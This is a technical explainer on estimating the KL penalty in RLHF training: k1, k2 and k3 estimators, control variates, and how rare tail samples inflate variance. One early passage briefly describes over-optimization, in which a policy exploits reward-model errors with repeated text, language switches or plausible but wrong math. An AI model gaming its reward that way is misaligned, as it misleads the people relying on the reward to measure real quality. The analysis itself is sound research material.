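# Estimating the KL penalty in RLHF: when control variates reduce variance and when they introduce bias

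## The KL penalty and why it is estimated from samples

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Most versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Nobody can compute it exactly over all possible responses, so training code estimates it from the responses the model generates, using one of several methods that behave quite differently.

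### The objective

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Sampling a token, appending it and repeating the process produces a response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

One network therefore defines a distribution over next tokens and also a distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy, written π. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. With R(x, y) for the reward, training seeks the policy that maximizes

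average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution in theory, which Lambert (2026) derives step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The best policy gives each response its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the better one's odds against the other increase by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A small β thus permits very large departures from the reference where they increase the reward.

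### Two directions of KL

The KL divergence between two distributions is an average log-ratio, and its value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. The penalty in the objective above is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the policy. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is the average of log(π_ref/π) over samples from the reference. Neither can be negative, and both are zero when the two distributions are the same.

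In this example, only three tokens can follow the prompt. The last two columns below show each token's contribution to the two divergences, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Next token | π | π_ref | log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.470 | 0.376 | −0.235 |
| no | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.457 | −0.087 | 0.137 |
| maybe | 0.01 | 0.20 | −2.996 | −0.030 | 0.599 |
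| Total | | | | 0.259 | 0.501 |

The forward KL is nearly twice the reverse KL because of "maybe", a token that the reference produces a fifth of the time and the policy almost never does. The forward KL gives that token a weight of 0.20, while the reverse KL gives it only 0.01. The reverse KL therefore penalizes the policy only lightly for dropping tokens that the reference produces, but heavily for often producing tokens that the reference almost never would. When the policy has barely moved, the two directions give nearly the same value. For example, probabilities of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 against the same reference give 0.00082 nats either way.

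Papers differ on which direction of the KL divergence they call "forward". *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, uses it for KL(π‖π_ref), so readers comparing papers should go by the order of the arguments rather than the label.

### What the penalty is for

The main reason to keep the policy close to the reference model is that the reward is imperfect. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores mean little on text unlike anything in that set. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, which is called over-optimization. Lambert lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer. *Learning to summarize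 from human feedback* (2020) used the penalty both to keep outputs near those the reward model had seen and as an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to keep exploring and deters it from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

Sources disagree about how well the penalty does its main job of limiting over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments that trained policies against a proxy reward model, then scored them with a "gold" reward model that stood in for real preferences. At a given KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty coefficient, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and the paper's other reinforcement learning runs used no penalty. Lambert, by contrast, says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization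 at a given KL distance. The experiment is the better evidence, though it covers only one setup. Even if the penalty only acts like early stopping, that has some value in real training, where there is no gold score to show when to stop.

People also hope that staying near the reference will preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT models got worse on some public language benchmarks even though they were trained with a KL penalty. The researchers tried to fix this by mixing in gradients from ordinary pretraining text. A 2026 result by Shenfeld and colleagues, which Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, supports this hope. They found that the loss of old abilities closely follows the KL divergence between the initial and the trained model (R² = 0.96).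 However, they measured the forward KL, which puts the initial model first, while the penalty is a reverse KL. The table above shows how much the two can differ once a policy drops something that the reference used to do.

### From tokens to whole responses

The objective concerns whole responses, but the model supplies probabilities one token at a time. The chain rule connects the two. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and averaging over responses from the policy gives

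KL over responses = average over y from π of Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)).

The sequence KL is the expected sum of the next-token KLs along responses sampled from the policy. Suppose the three-token example is the first step of a two-token response, and the next-token KL at the second step is 0.1 after "yes", 0.4 after "no" and 1.0 after "maybe". The sequence KL is then 0.259 + 0.80 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.425 nats. The second step after "maybe" has the largest KL but adds the least to the total, because the policy samples "maybe" only 1% of the time.

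Each next-token KL is a sum over the vocabulary, which a computer can manage, but the exact KL over whole responses requires that sum at every possible prefix. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, which is short by the standards of later reasoning models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵¹²⁰ sequences of that length. No shortcut is available for two arbitrary language models, because a network's probabilities after one prefix do not determine its probabilities after another. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls the exact computation intractable. The KL is instead estimated by sampling some responses and averaging over them.

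### Judging an estimate

An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from samples. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), the blog post that much of current practice is based on, starts with the most direct estimator of the KL, which averages the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) over samples from the policy. The single-sample version is called k1.

In the three-token example, k1 returns 0.470 on 80 percent of draws, −0.457 on 19 percent and −2.996 on 1 percent. Its average is 0.259, exactly the reverse KL, so its bias, the difference between an estimator's average and the true value, is zero. Its variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, is 0.239. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.49, almost twice the KL being estimated. One draw in five gives a negative estimate, although a KL divergence is never negative.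 *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reports the same problems with real models, where the simple estimator is unbiased but very noisy and can fall below zero.

Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so 100 samples bring the standard deviation down to 0.049, but averaging does not reduce bias. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, equals the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator that ignores the samples and always returns 0.3 has a bias of 0.041 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 0.0017. The average of k1 needs 144 samples to do as well. With more samples, k1 keeps improving and the constant does not, so a little bias may be worth accepting in a small batch but not in a large one.

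### How training uses the penalty

Policy gradient methods sample responses and adjust the model's parameters to make responses that score above a baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that can take several steps on one batch, limits how much a step can gain by changing a token's probability, and trains another network, the value function, to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the limit but drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper) and uses their average reward as the baseline.

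InstructGPT used PPO and put the penalty in the reward. The reward model usually scores a response once, at the end, while the penalty applies at every token. The code subtracts β times the log-ratio of the sampled token, which is k1. GRPO moves the penalty from the reward to the loss and replaces k1 with k3, which is k1 plus a mean-zero term meant to cancel noise. *DeepSeekMath* gives brief reasons for both changes: a separate loss term avoids complicating the calculation that compares each response with its group, and k3 is an unbiased estimator that is never negative. GRPO thus changed the estimator and its placement together, and many later systems copied both.

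Most RLHF implementations still include a KL distance to a reference policy, according to Lambert (as of November 2026). In training with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Some of these recipes keep a weak penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001, against 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, though these coefficients are only loosely comparable because their effect depends on the scale of the reward and on how the code averages over tokens. Other recipes, like *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), set β to zero. Lambert names Magistral, Open Reasoner Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models trained without the penalty, and attributes the change to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to exploit. Such rewards make it less risky for developers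 to let the policy explore further.

Recipes for agents, models that work through many steps with tools, have also dropped the KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5's recipe removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference policy. In experiments for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0.

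Dropping the penalty has a drawback even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β shrinks toward zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This is the fully correct policy closest to the reference. When β is exactly zero, this policy and one that gives the same correct answer every time have the same objective value.

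### Measuring the divergence and supplying a gradient

Training code uses a KL estimate in two ways, the first of which is measurement. Lambert shows curves from a GRPO run on the OLMo 2 7B model with β = 0, where the KL had no effect on training but the team still logged it. He notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Early RLHF code also compared the estimated KL with a target and moved β up or down by at most 2 percent at each update, so an error in the estimate changed the strength of the penalty. For measurement and adjustments like these, bias and variance are all one needs to know about an estimator.

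The other job is to pull the policy back toward the reference, and for that the derivative of the penalty with respect to the model's parameters matters more than its value. The parameters affect the KL both by setting the log-ratio of any given response and by determining which responses the policy samples. Differentiating an estimate on responses that have already been sampled captures only the first effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating a log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens does not in general give the gradient of the KL, and Shah and colleagues show how unbiased estimates can lead to biased gradients. The simplest example is k1 used as a loss term. Averaged over samples from the policy, its value is exactly the KL but its derivative is exactly zero, so a training run can log an accurate KL even though the penalty, on average, does nothing to pull the policy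 toward the reference.

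## Choosing an estimator for the size of the KL

Schulman assumes that the code can look up the probability of any sample under both distributions but cannot sum over all the possibilities. The sum may be too expensive, or the code may have kept only the log-probability of each sampled token and thrown the rest of the distribution away. Each sample then supplies one useful number, the ratio

r = π_ref(y) / π(y),

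which is above 1 when the sample is more probable under the reference than under the policy. Here y can be a single token or a whole response, and the algebra is the same for both.

Suppose only two tokens can follow a prompt. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The reverse KL is 0.0204 nats, and r is 1.2 for the first token and 0.8 for the second. The table shows what Schulman's three estimators return.

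| Estimator | Formula | First token | Second token | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | −0.1823 | 0.2231 | 0.0204 | 0.2027 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0208 | 0.0041 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.0177 | 0.0231 | 0.0204 | 0.0027 |

All three use the same two log-probabilities and need almost no computation. k3 is clearly the best on this example, with the right mean and a standard deviation 74 times smaller than k1's. But the policy and the reference are very close here, and the ranking changes as they move apart.

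### The log-ratio, k1

Because −log r equals log(π/π_ref), k1 is the plain log-ratio, which is unbiased but noisy. It is noisy because its positive and negative values nearly cancel, leaving the KL as a small remainder. In the table, its two values have opposite signs and are each about ten times the size of the KL.

The problem gets worse as the policies get closer. If the probabilities differ by a small fraction ε, the log-ratios are on the order of ε and the KL is on the order of ε². The variance of k1 is then close to twice the KL, so its standard deviation is about √(2/KL) times the KL. This ratio is 9.9 in the two-token example and 141 at a KL of 0.0001, where reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the KL would require averaging two million samples.

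Schulman says that k1 is negative for half of the samples. That is about right when the distributions are close, but the share falls as they move apart. The negative values are necessary because they offset the positive ones. Replacing them with zero would give an average of 0.112 in the two-token example, more than five times the true KL.

### The squared log-ratio, k2

Squaring the log-ratio removes the cancellation, because every sample then gives a positive measure of how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger. Schulman had been using this trick in code and wrote the post to explain it.

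However, k2 is biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to individual reasoning steps, gives its exact mean as half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL, which need not equal the KL. The bias can go in either direction. In the two-token example, k2 is 1.7 percent too high on average. In the earlier example with the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe", its mean is 0.153 against a true KL of 0.259, which is 41 percent too low.

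To explain why the bias is small for close policies, Schulman uses the family of f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(r) over samples from the policy, for some convex function f. The reverse KL has f(x) = −log x, and the mean of k2 has f(x) = ½(log x)². When a small change θ in the parameters separates the two distributions, every f-divergence with a smooth f equals

½ f″(1) · θᵀFθ + terms of third order and higher,

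where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to its parameters. Both functions have f″(1) = 1, so the KL and the mean of k2 agree up to second order.

The function ½(log x)² is convex only up to x = e ≈ 2.72, so the mean of k2 is not strictly an f-divergence once some ratio exceeds that value. The conclusion for close policies still holds, because the expansion depends only on how f behaves near 1.

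The same result follows from a short calculation, which also leads to k3. The average of r under the policy is the sum of π · (π_ref/π), which is the sum of π_ref, which is 1. Adding r − 1 to −log r therefore leaves the average at the KL. If L stands for log r, then r is e^L, and expanding the exponential gives

r − 1 − log r = e^L − 1 − L = L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24 + …

The left side is k3, and the first term on the right is k2. When the ratios are all close to 1, the later terms are tiny, so the two estimators are almost equal on every sample. When some ratios are far from 1, the later terms make up the bias of k2.

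### Adding a term with mean zero, k3

The r − 1 in k3 is a control variate. A control variate is a second quantity that is computed from the same samples and has a known true average. The difference between its batch average and its true average measures how unrepresentative the batch is in that respect, so the code can adjust the main estimate to match.

Here the known average is that of r, which is 1. Suppose that a batch happens to contain too many of the tokens that are more probable under the reference. The average of r in that batch is then likely to be above 1, and the average of k1 is likely to be too low, because those tokens have negative values of −log r. Adding r − 1 pushes the estimate back up. The correction can have any fixed strength λ:

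estimate = −log r + λ(r − 1).

Since r − 1 has mean zero, the estimator's mean is the KL for any λ. Setting λ = 0 gives k1 and λ = 1 gives k3.

Schulman points out that the λ with the lowest variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate. He instead chooses λ = 1 because the resulting estimate, r − 1 − log r, is never negative. The straight line r − 1 touches the curve log r at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. No other value of λ guarantees this, because the estimate is always zero at r = 1 and its slope there is λ − 1. If that slope isn't zero, the estimate falls below zero on one side of r = 1.

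The gap between a convex function and its tangent line is called a Bregman divergence, and the same construction gives the estimator f(r) − f′(1)(r − 1) for other f-divergences. With f(x) = x log x, this becomes r log r − (r − 1), which estimates the forward KL from samples of the policy and is also never negative. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) derives its estimators for both directions of the KL this way.

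An estimator that is never negative can still have high variance, as k3 sometimes does. Negative values and high variance are therefore less closely linked than that paper suggests when it attributes the high variance of k1 to the fact that k1 can be negative while the KL cannot.

### The best coefficient and a test for k3

Whether a control variate helps depends on how its variance compares with its covariance with the original estimator. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, set out the general case. Let f be the quantity to average and g a control variate with known mean G. The estimator f + α(g − G) is unbiased for any fixed α, and its variance for one sample is

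Var(f) + α² Var(g) + 2α Cov(f, g).

The variance of f + αg is lowest at α = −Cov(f, g)/Var(g), where it equals Var(f) · (1 − ρ²), with ρ the correlation between f and g. A control variate therefore reduces variance substantially only when the correlation is strong. The textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* calculates that a correlation of 0.95 reduces variance as much as taking ten times as many samples, 0.90 as much as five times as many, and 0.70 as much as only about twice as many.

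For the KL, f is −log r and g is r − 1. Because g has a mean of zero, the covariance is just the average of their product:

Cov(−log r, r − 1) = average of (−r log r) + average of log r.

The average of r log r under the policy is the forward KL, because the factor r converts an average over the policy into one over the reference. The average of log r is minus the reverse KL. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of −log r and r − 1 is therefore −J, where J is the sum of the two KL divergences. This covariance is negative whenever the two distributions differ. A small positive λ then reduces the variance, if the variance of r is finite.

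The variance of r under the policy is the chi-squared divergence χ²(π_ref‖π), written χ² from here on. Substituting both into the general formula gives

variance at λ = Var(k1) + λ²χ² − 2λJ,

which is lowest at

λ* = J / χ².

Setting λ = 1 gives k3 and changes the variance relative to k1 by χ² − 2J, so k3 has lower variance than k1 only if χ² < 2J, or equivalently λ* > ½. Amini and colleagues note that λ = 1 still reduces the variance when λ* > 1, but that it is not generally guaranteed to do at least as well as k1.

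In the two-token example, χ² is 0.0400 and J is 0.0405, so λ* is 1.01 and k3, which uses λ = 1, is almost optimal. With only two possible tokens, λ* removes the noise entirely and every sample returns 0.0204, but a real vocabulary would leave some noise. A λ* near 1 is typical of close policies, because each KL divergence is then about half of χ² and their sum, J, is about equal to χ². Schulman chose λ = 1 to keep the estimates non-negative, and for close policies this choice also gives nearly the lowest variance.

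The "yes", "no" and "maybe" example fails the test because χ² is 3.79 and 2J is only 1.52. The standard deviation of k3 is 1.58, about three times the 0.49 of k1. Nearly all of χ² comes from "maybe", which the policy samples 1 percent of the time. The best coefficient is 0.20, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.29.

If the reference never gives any sample more than 3.5 times the probability that the policy gives it, k3 is certain to have lower variance than k1. This condition is easier to check than the test itself, and it is sufficient because χ² − 2J is the average of (r − 1)(r − 1 − 2 log r), which is negative for every r below 3.51 except at r = 1, where it is zero. k3 can still have lower variance when some ratios are larger, but each of those ratios adds a positive term to the average, weighted by how often the policy produces it.

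### How the ranking changes with distance

Schulman compared the estimators on two pairs of normal distributions with variance 1 and different means, using ten million samples. The true KL was 0.005 for one pair and 0.5 for the other. When the KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for both k2 and k3, and k2 had a bias of 0.2 percent. When the KL was 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the KL for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 had a bias of 25 percent. Since k3 was unbiased and had a slightly smaller standard deviation than k2 at the larger KL, Schulman wrote that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

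These figures also follow from the variance formula. If the means differ by μ, the log-ratio has a normal distribution with variance μ², both KL divergences are μ²/2, J is μ², and χ² is exp(μ²) − 1. Then

Var(k3) = μ² + (exp(μ²) − 1) − 2μ².

The rows for 0.005 and 0.5 in the next table reproduce Schulman's results, and the other rows extend the calculation. The bias and standard deviations are expressed as multiples of the true KL.

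| True KL | Bias of k2 | SD of k1 | SD of k2 | SD of k3 | λ* | SD at λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.995 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 6.3 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.45 | 3.52 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The advantage of k3 over k1 is very large at the top of the table, modest at a KL of 0.5, and gone by a KL of about 0.63. At a KL of 2, the standard deviation of k3 is 3.5 times the KL, while that of k1 equals the KL. k3 loses its advantage because the variance of k1 grows in proportion to the KL, while the variance of r grows exponentially.

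k3 needs far fewer samples than k1 when the KL is small, but far more when it is large. For the estimate's standard deviation to be a tenth of the KL, k1 needs 40,000 samples and k3 about 200 at a KL of 0.005. At a KL of 2, k1 needs 100 samples and k3 about 1,240.

Schulman's conclusion about k2 and k3 also holds only over a limited range. Once the KL passes about 0.73, k2 varies less than k3, although by then its bias is more than a third of the KL. When the KL is small, the bias hardly matters. The noise in k2 falls to the size of its bias only after about 320,000 samples when the KL is 0.005, but after 48 when the KL is 0.5. For logging alone, k2 and k3 are interchangeable when the policies are close, and k3 is safer at moderate distances because more samples will always improve it.

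The same training run can fall at both ends of this table. A response of 200 tokens with an average KL of 0.01 per token has a total KL of 2. An estimate of the KL for each token's distribution belongs near the top, where k3 is far better than k1, but an estimate that plugs the whole response's ratio into the formula belongs near the bottom, where k1 is better. The exact crossing point of 0.63 should not be applied to language models, because their log-ratios are not normally distributed. The χ² test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

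### An experiment with 100 choices

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared the three estimators on distributions over 100 options, few enough to compute the KL exactly. To make the reference, they drew a score for each option from a standard normal distribution and turned the scores into probabilities. To make the policy, they added a second set of standard normal scores to the first. They then averaged each estimator over n samples, repeated the experiment 100 times, and plotted the mean squared error against n.

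With few samples, both k2 and k3 had lower error than k1. With many samples, the error of k2 stopped falling because of its bias, and k1 became more accurate than k2. Overall, k3 had lower error than k1. Tang and Munos took this as support for Schulman's observation.

This evidence covers only one distance between the policy and the reference. As the number of options grows, the log-ratio in Tang and Munos's setup approaches a normal distribution with variance 1 under the policy, which is the KL = 0.5 row of the table. With 100 options, the KL varies between draws but is typically near 0.5. The formulas for this row predict that k2 should beat k1 below about 16 samples and lose to it above that, and that k3 should have about 28 percent less variance than k1 at every sample size. This agrees with the pattern Tang and Munos report. If the second set of scores had a standard deviation of 2,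 the same reasoning would put the KL near 2, where k3 does much worse than k1.

### Fitting the coefficient

Since λ* is never worse than k1 or k3, an obvious idea is to estimate it, usually by regression. The best coefficient is minus the slope of the line that best predicts −log r from r − 1, which can be fitted on a batch of samples. *Variance Reduction Techniques* warns that using the same samples for both the coefficient and the estimate introduces some bias, because the coefficient is no longer fixed in advance. Fitting the coefficient on a separate pilot batch avoids this bias. So does cross-fitting, which splits the samples into groups and gives each group a coefficient fitted on the others.

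In two experiments on language models, fitting the coefficient did not help. Amini and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 samples for a GPT-2 model they trained to write positive film reviews, and found the same standard deviation as for k1 to two decimal places. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for another model trained with the same recipe. For single whole responses with an average KL of 6.69 nats, the standard deviation was 3.32 for k1 and 11.44 with the fitted coefficient. The true λ* cannot do worse than k1, so the fitted value must have been quite inaccurate. This is plausible because λ* depends on χ², which depends heavily on samples that a pilot batch may not contain.

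Even a perfectly fitted coefficient would help little at such distances. In the Gaussian case, at a KL of 0.005, λ* is as precise as k1 with 200 times as many samples, but k3 already provides almost all of that gain. At a KL of 0.5, k1 needs 2.4 times as many samples to match λ*, and at a KL of 2 it needs only 8 percent more. A fitted coefficient is most useful at intermediate distances, where k1 and k3 are about equally noisy. Elsewhere, using k3 for close distributions and k1 for distant ones loses little.

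### When the estimates are unbiased

Everything above assumes that the samples come from the policy itself, the same distribution whose probabilities appear in r. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which returns k3 for each token, the result on tokens from any other source is still a non-negative divergence but estimates neither of the two KL divergences. This mismatch is hard to notice because k3 returns plausible positive numbers whatever the samples are. With k1, a negative average over a large batch can reveal it.

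Ordinary decoding settings can break this condition. Many systems generate text with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, or at a temperature other than 1, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the code then scores the tokens with the model's unmodified probabilities, the samples and the scores come from different distributions. If top-p sampling removes "maybe" from the three-token example, the average of k1 becomes 0.292, fairly close to the true 0.259, but the average of k3 drops to 0.100. The policy produced "maybe" only once in a hundred draws, but without those draws the average of r falls below 1, which lowers the average of k3. Re and colleagues generated their responses at temperature 1 with no such filtering.

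The other condition is that the policy gives some probability to everything the reference does. Amini and colleagues mention in a footnote that the zero mean of r − 1 depends on this. If the policy gives zero probability to a set of tokens whose total probability under the reference is 0.2, the average of r is 0.8 and k3 is biased low by 0.2. This does not affect k1, which needs only the reverse condition, that the reference gives some probability to everything the policy produces. If that fails, the reverse KL is infinite. A language model's output layer normally gives every token a probability above zero, so both conditions hold unless the code masks some tokens, for example to force the output into a fixed format. With masking, k3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL between the masked distributions only if the code applies the same mask to both models and rescales the remaining probabilities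 to sum to one.

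## Checking whether rare samples dominate the estimate

The χ² test needs χ², which training code does not have and cannot easily estimate. Both χ² and the variance of k3 can come almost entirely from tail samples, which are tokens or responses that the policy rarely produces but that are far more likely under the reference. A batch without any of these samples can show no sign of a problem even though its k3 average is far too low.

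### A token seen once in a thousand draws

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL is 0.0997 nats.

| Quantity | First token | Second token | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.901 | 100 | 1 | 3.13 |
| k1 | 0.104 | −4.605 | 0.0997 | 0.149 |
| k3 | 0.0053 | 94.4 | 0.0997 | 2.98 |

k3 is 20 times as noisy as k1 here, and the best coefficient λ* is 0.048, nowhere near the 1 that k3 uses. About 95 percent of k3's mean comes from the second token, which the policy produces once in a thousand draws.

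A batch of 100 draws misses that token 90 percent of the time. Every k3 value in the batch is then 0.0053, so the average is about a twentieth of the true KL of 0.0997. In another 9 percent of batches the token appears exactly once and the average jumps to 0.95, almost ten times too high. No batch of 100 can give an average near the true KL. k3 is still unbiased, because the rare high averages balance the common low ones over many batches. On the same draws, k1 is much closer to the true value, with an average of 0.104 when the token is missing and 0.057 when it appears once.

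If a batch doesn't contain the second token, all its k3 values are identical, so their sample standard deviation is zero and error bars can't be used to detect the problem. Reducing the true standard deviation of the average to a tenth of the KL takes about 90,000 draws with k3 and 223 with k1.

### A small KL does not rule this out

Tail samples can matter however close the two models are, so a low KL reading is not enough to trust k3. If the policy's probability for the second token falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the KL increases only from 0.100 to 0.105, but the standard deviation of k3 increases from 3 to 100.

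The same thing happens with normal distributions, without a specially chosen token. Suppose the reference has mean 0 and variance 1, and the policy has the same mean but a smaller variance σ². The average of r² under the policy is σ²/√(2σ² − 1) when σ² is above 0.5. When σ² is 0.5 or below, both this average and the variance of k3 are infinite, because r² grows in the tails at least as fast as the policy's probability density falls.

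| σ² | True KL | SD of k1 | SD of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0027 | 0.071 | 0.011 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.51 | 0.092 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.35 | infinite |

k3 loses its advantage over k1 at a KL of about 0.04. When the two normal distributions differed in their means instead, that happened at about 0.63. At a KL of 0.097, a shift in the mean gives k3 a standard deviation of 0.14, while a narrowing of the policy makes it infinite. The size of the KL therefore says little about whether k3 is safe. It also matters how the policy has moved, and narrowing is the dangerous direction because it leaves the reference with probability in places the policy almost never visits.

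When the variance of k3 is infinite, its average still converges to the KL, but more slowly than the usual 1/√n, and a standard error computed from the batch does not measure the estimate's uncertainty. For a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit, the variance can be infinite only if the model gives some token a probability of zero. In practice, though, a finite variance is little different from an infinite one if it comes from tokens that no batch will ever contain.

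### Why training produces tail samples

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a language model's output distribution. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how GRPO training moves the typical probability of sampled tokens towards near-certainty. It attributes this partly to the clipping rule, which favors increases in probability, and partly to giving every token in a successful response the same credit. Tail samples appear where the policy has become much more certain than the reference. High confidence alone does not make r large, since the reference may be nearly certain about the same tokens.

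The normal example has an exact counterpart in language models. A normal policy with variance 0.5 is the reference sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which means squaring the reference probabilities and rescaling them. If a language model's policy is its reference sharpened in this way, the average of r² equals the vocabulary size times the sum of the squared reference probabilities. With 100,000 tokens and a reference that gives its top token a probability of 0.7, this average is at least 49,000, so the standard deviation of k3 is above 220 even though the KL is at most 0.36.

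Optimizing the RLHF objective can also create rare samples with very large r. The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β). For example, if the reference answers a prompt correctly half of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, the ideal policy answers wrongly about once in 22,000 responses. For those wrong answers, r is about 11,000. The true KL is 0.693, but a batch of 1,000 responses contains no wrong answer 96 percent of the time, and k3 on whole responses then returns 0.193. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal but moves toward it, so k3 can become less accurate as the policy improves.

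### Single tokens and whole responses

The last example used the ratio of a whole response, which is the product of its token ratios. Code can also compute k3 for each token and sum the results. The mean of each token's k3 is the next-token KL, so by the chain rule the sum is an unbiased estimate of the same sequence KL, but its noise is very different from that of the whole-response version.

In the close pair from the previous section, the policy gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4. For a response of 200 independent tokens with these probabilities, the sequence KL is 4.08 nats.

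| Estimator for the 200-token response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 (the same either way) | 4.08 | 2.87 |
| k3 for each token, then summed | 4.08 | 0.04 |
| k3 on the ratio of the whole response | 4.08 | 50 |

The whole-response version of k3 is so noisy because multiplying 200 ratios turns small differences into huge ones. Every token ratio in this example is either 0.8 or 1.2, so no single token is unusual. Yet about half of the whole-response ratio's average comes from responses that together make up roughly three in a thousand of the policy's samples. Most of its variance comes from responses that together occur less than once in ten million samples, so a sample of practical size would not reveal the standard deviation of 50.

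General statements about k3 therefore need to specify whether they apply to a single token or a whole response. *expo* (2026), which adapts the strength of the KL penalty during training, uses the per-token k3 of standard GRPO and describes it as having lower variance than the plain log-ratio. Shah and colleagues say that practitioners often prefer k3 for this reason. k3 does have much lower variance when the two next-token distributions are close, but it usually does not when it is computed over a whole response of ordinary length.

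Computing k3 per token does not remove tail samples either. Suppose that at just one of the 200 positions, the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, while the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The standard deviation of the summed k3 then increases from 0.04 to 2.98. Reasoning responses run to thousands of tokens, so such positions have many chances to occur. k3 did well in Tang and Munos's experiment with 100 options, but that experiment was unlikely to show this problem, because its random scores would typically make the largest ratio about 20 and leave no option extremely rare under the policy.

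A diffusion language model starts from a masked text and fills it in over several steps, so it does not give a probability for each token given the ones before it, and the KL penalty has to be estimated over the whole response. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, train such models with a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response. They reject k3 because it exponentiates the difference between two such bounds, which tends to grow with the length of the response. Exponentiated bounds are also not true probabilities, so the average of r need not be 1 and k3's control variate no longer has a known mean.

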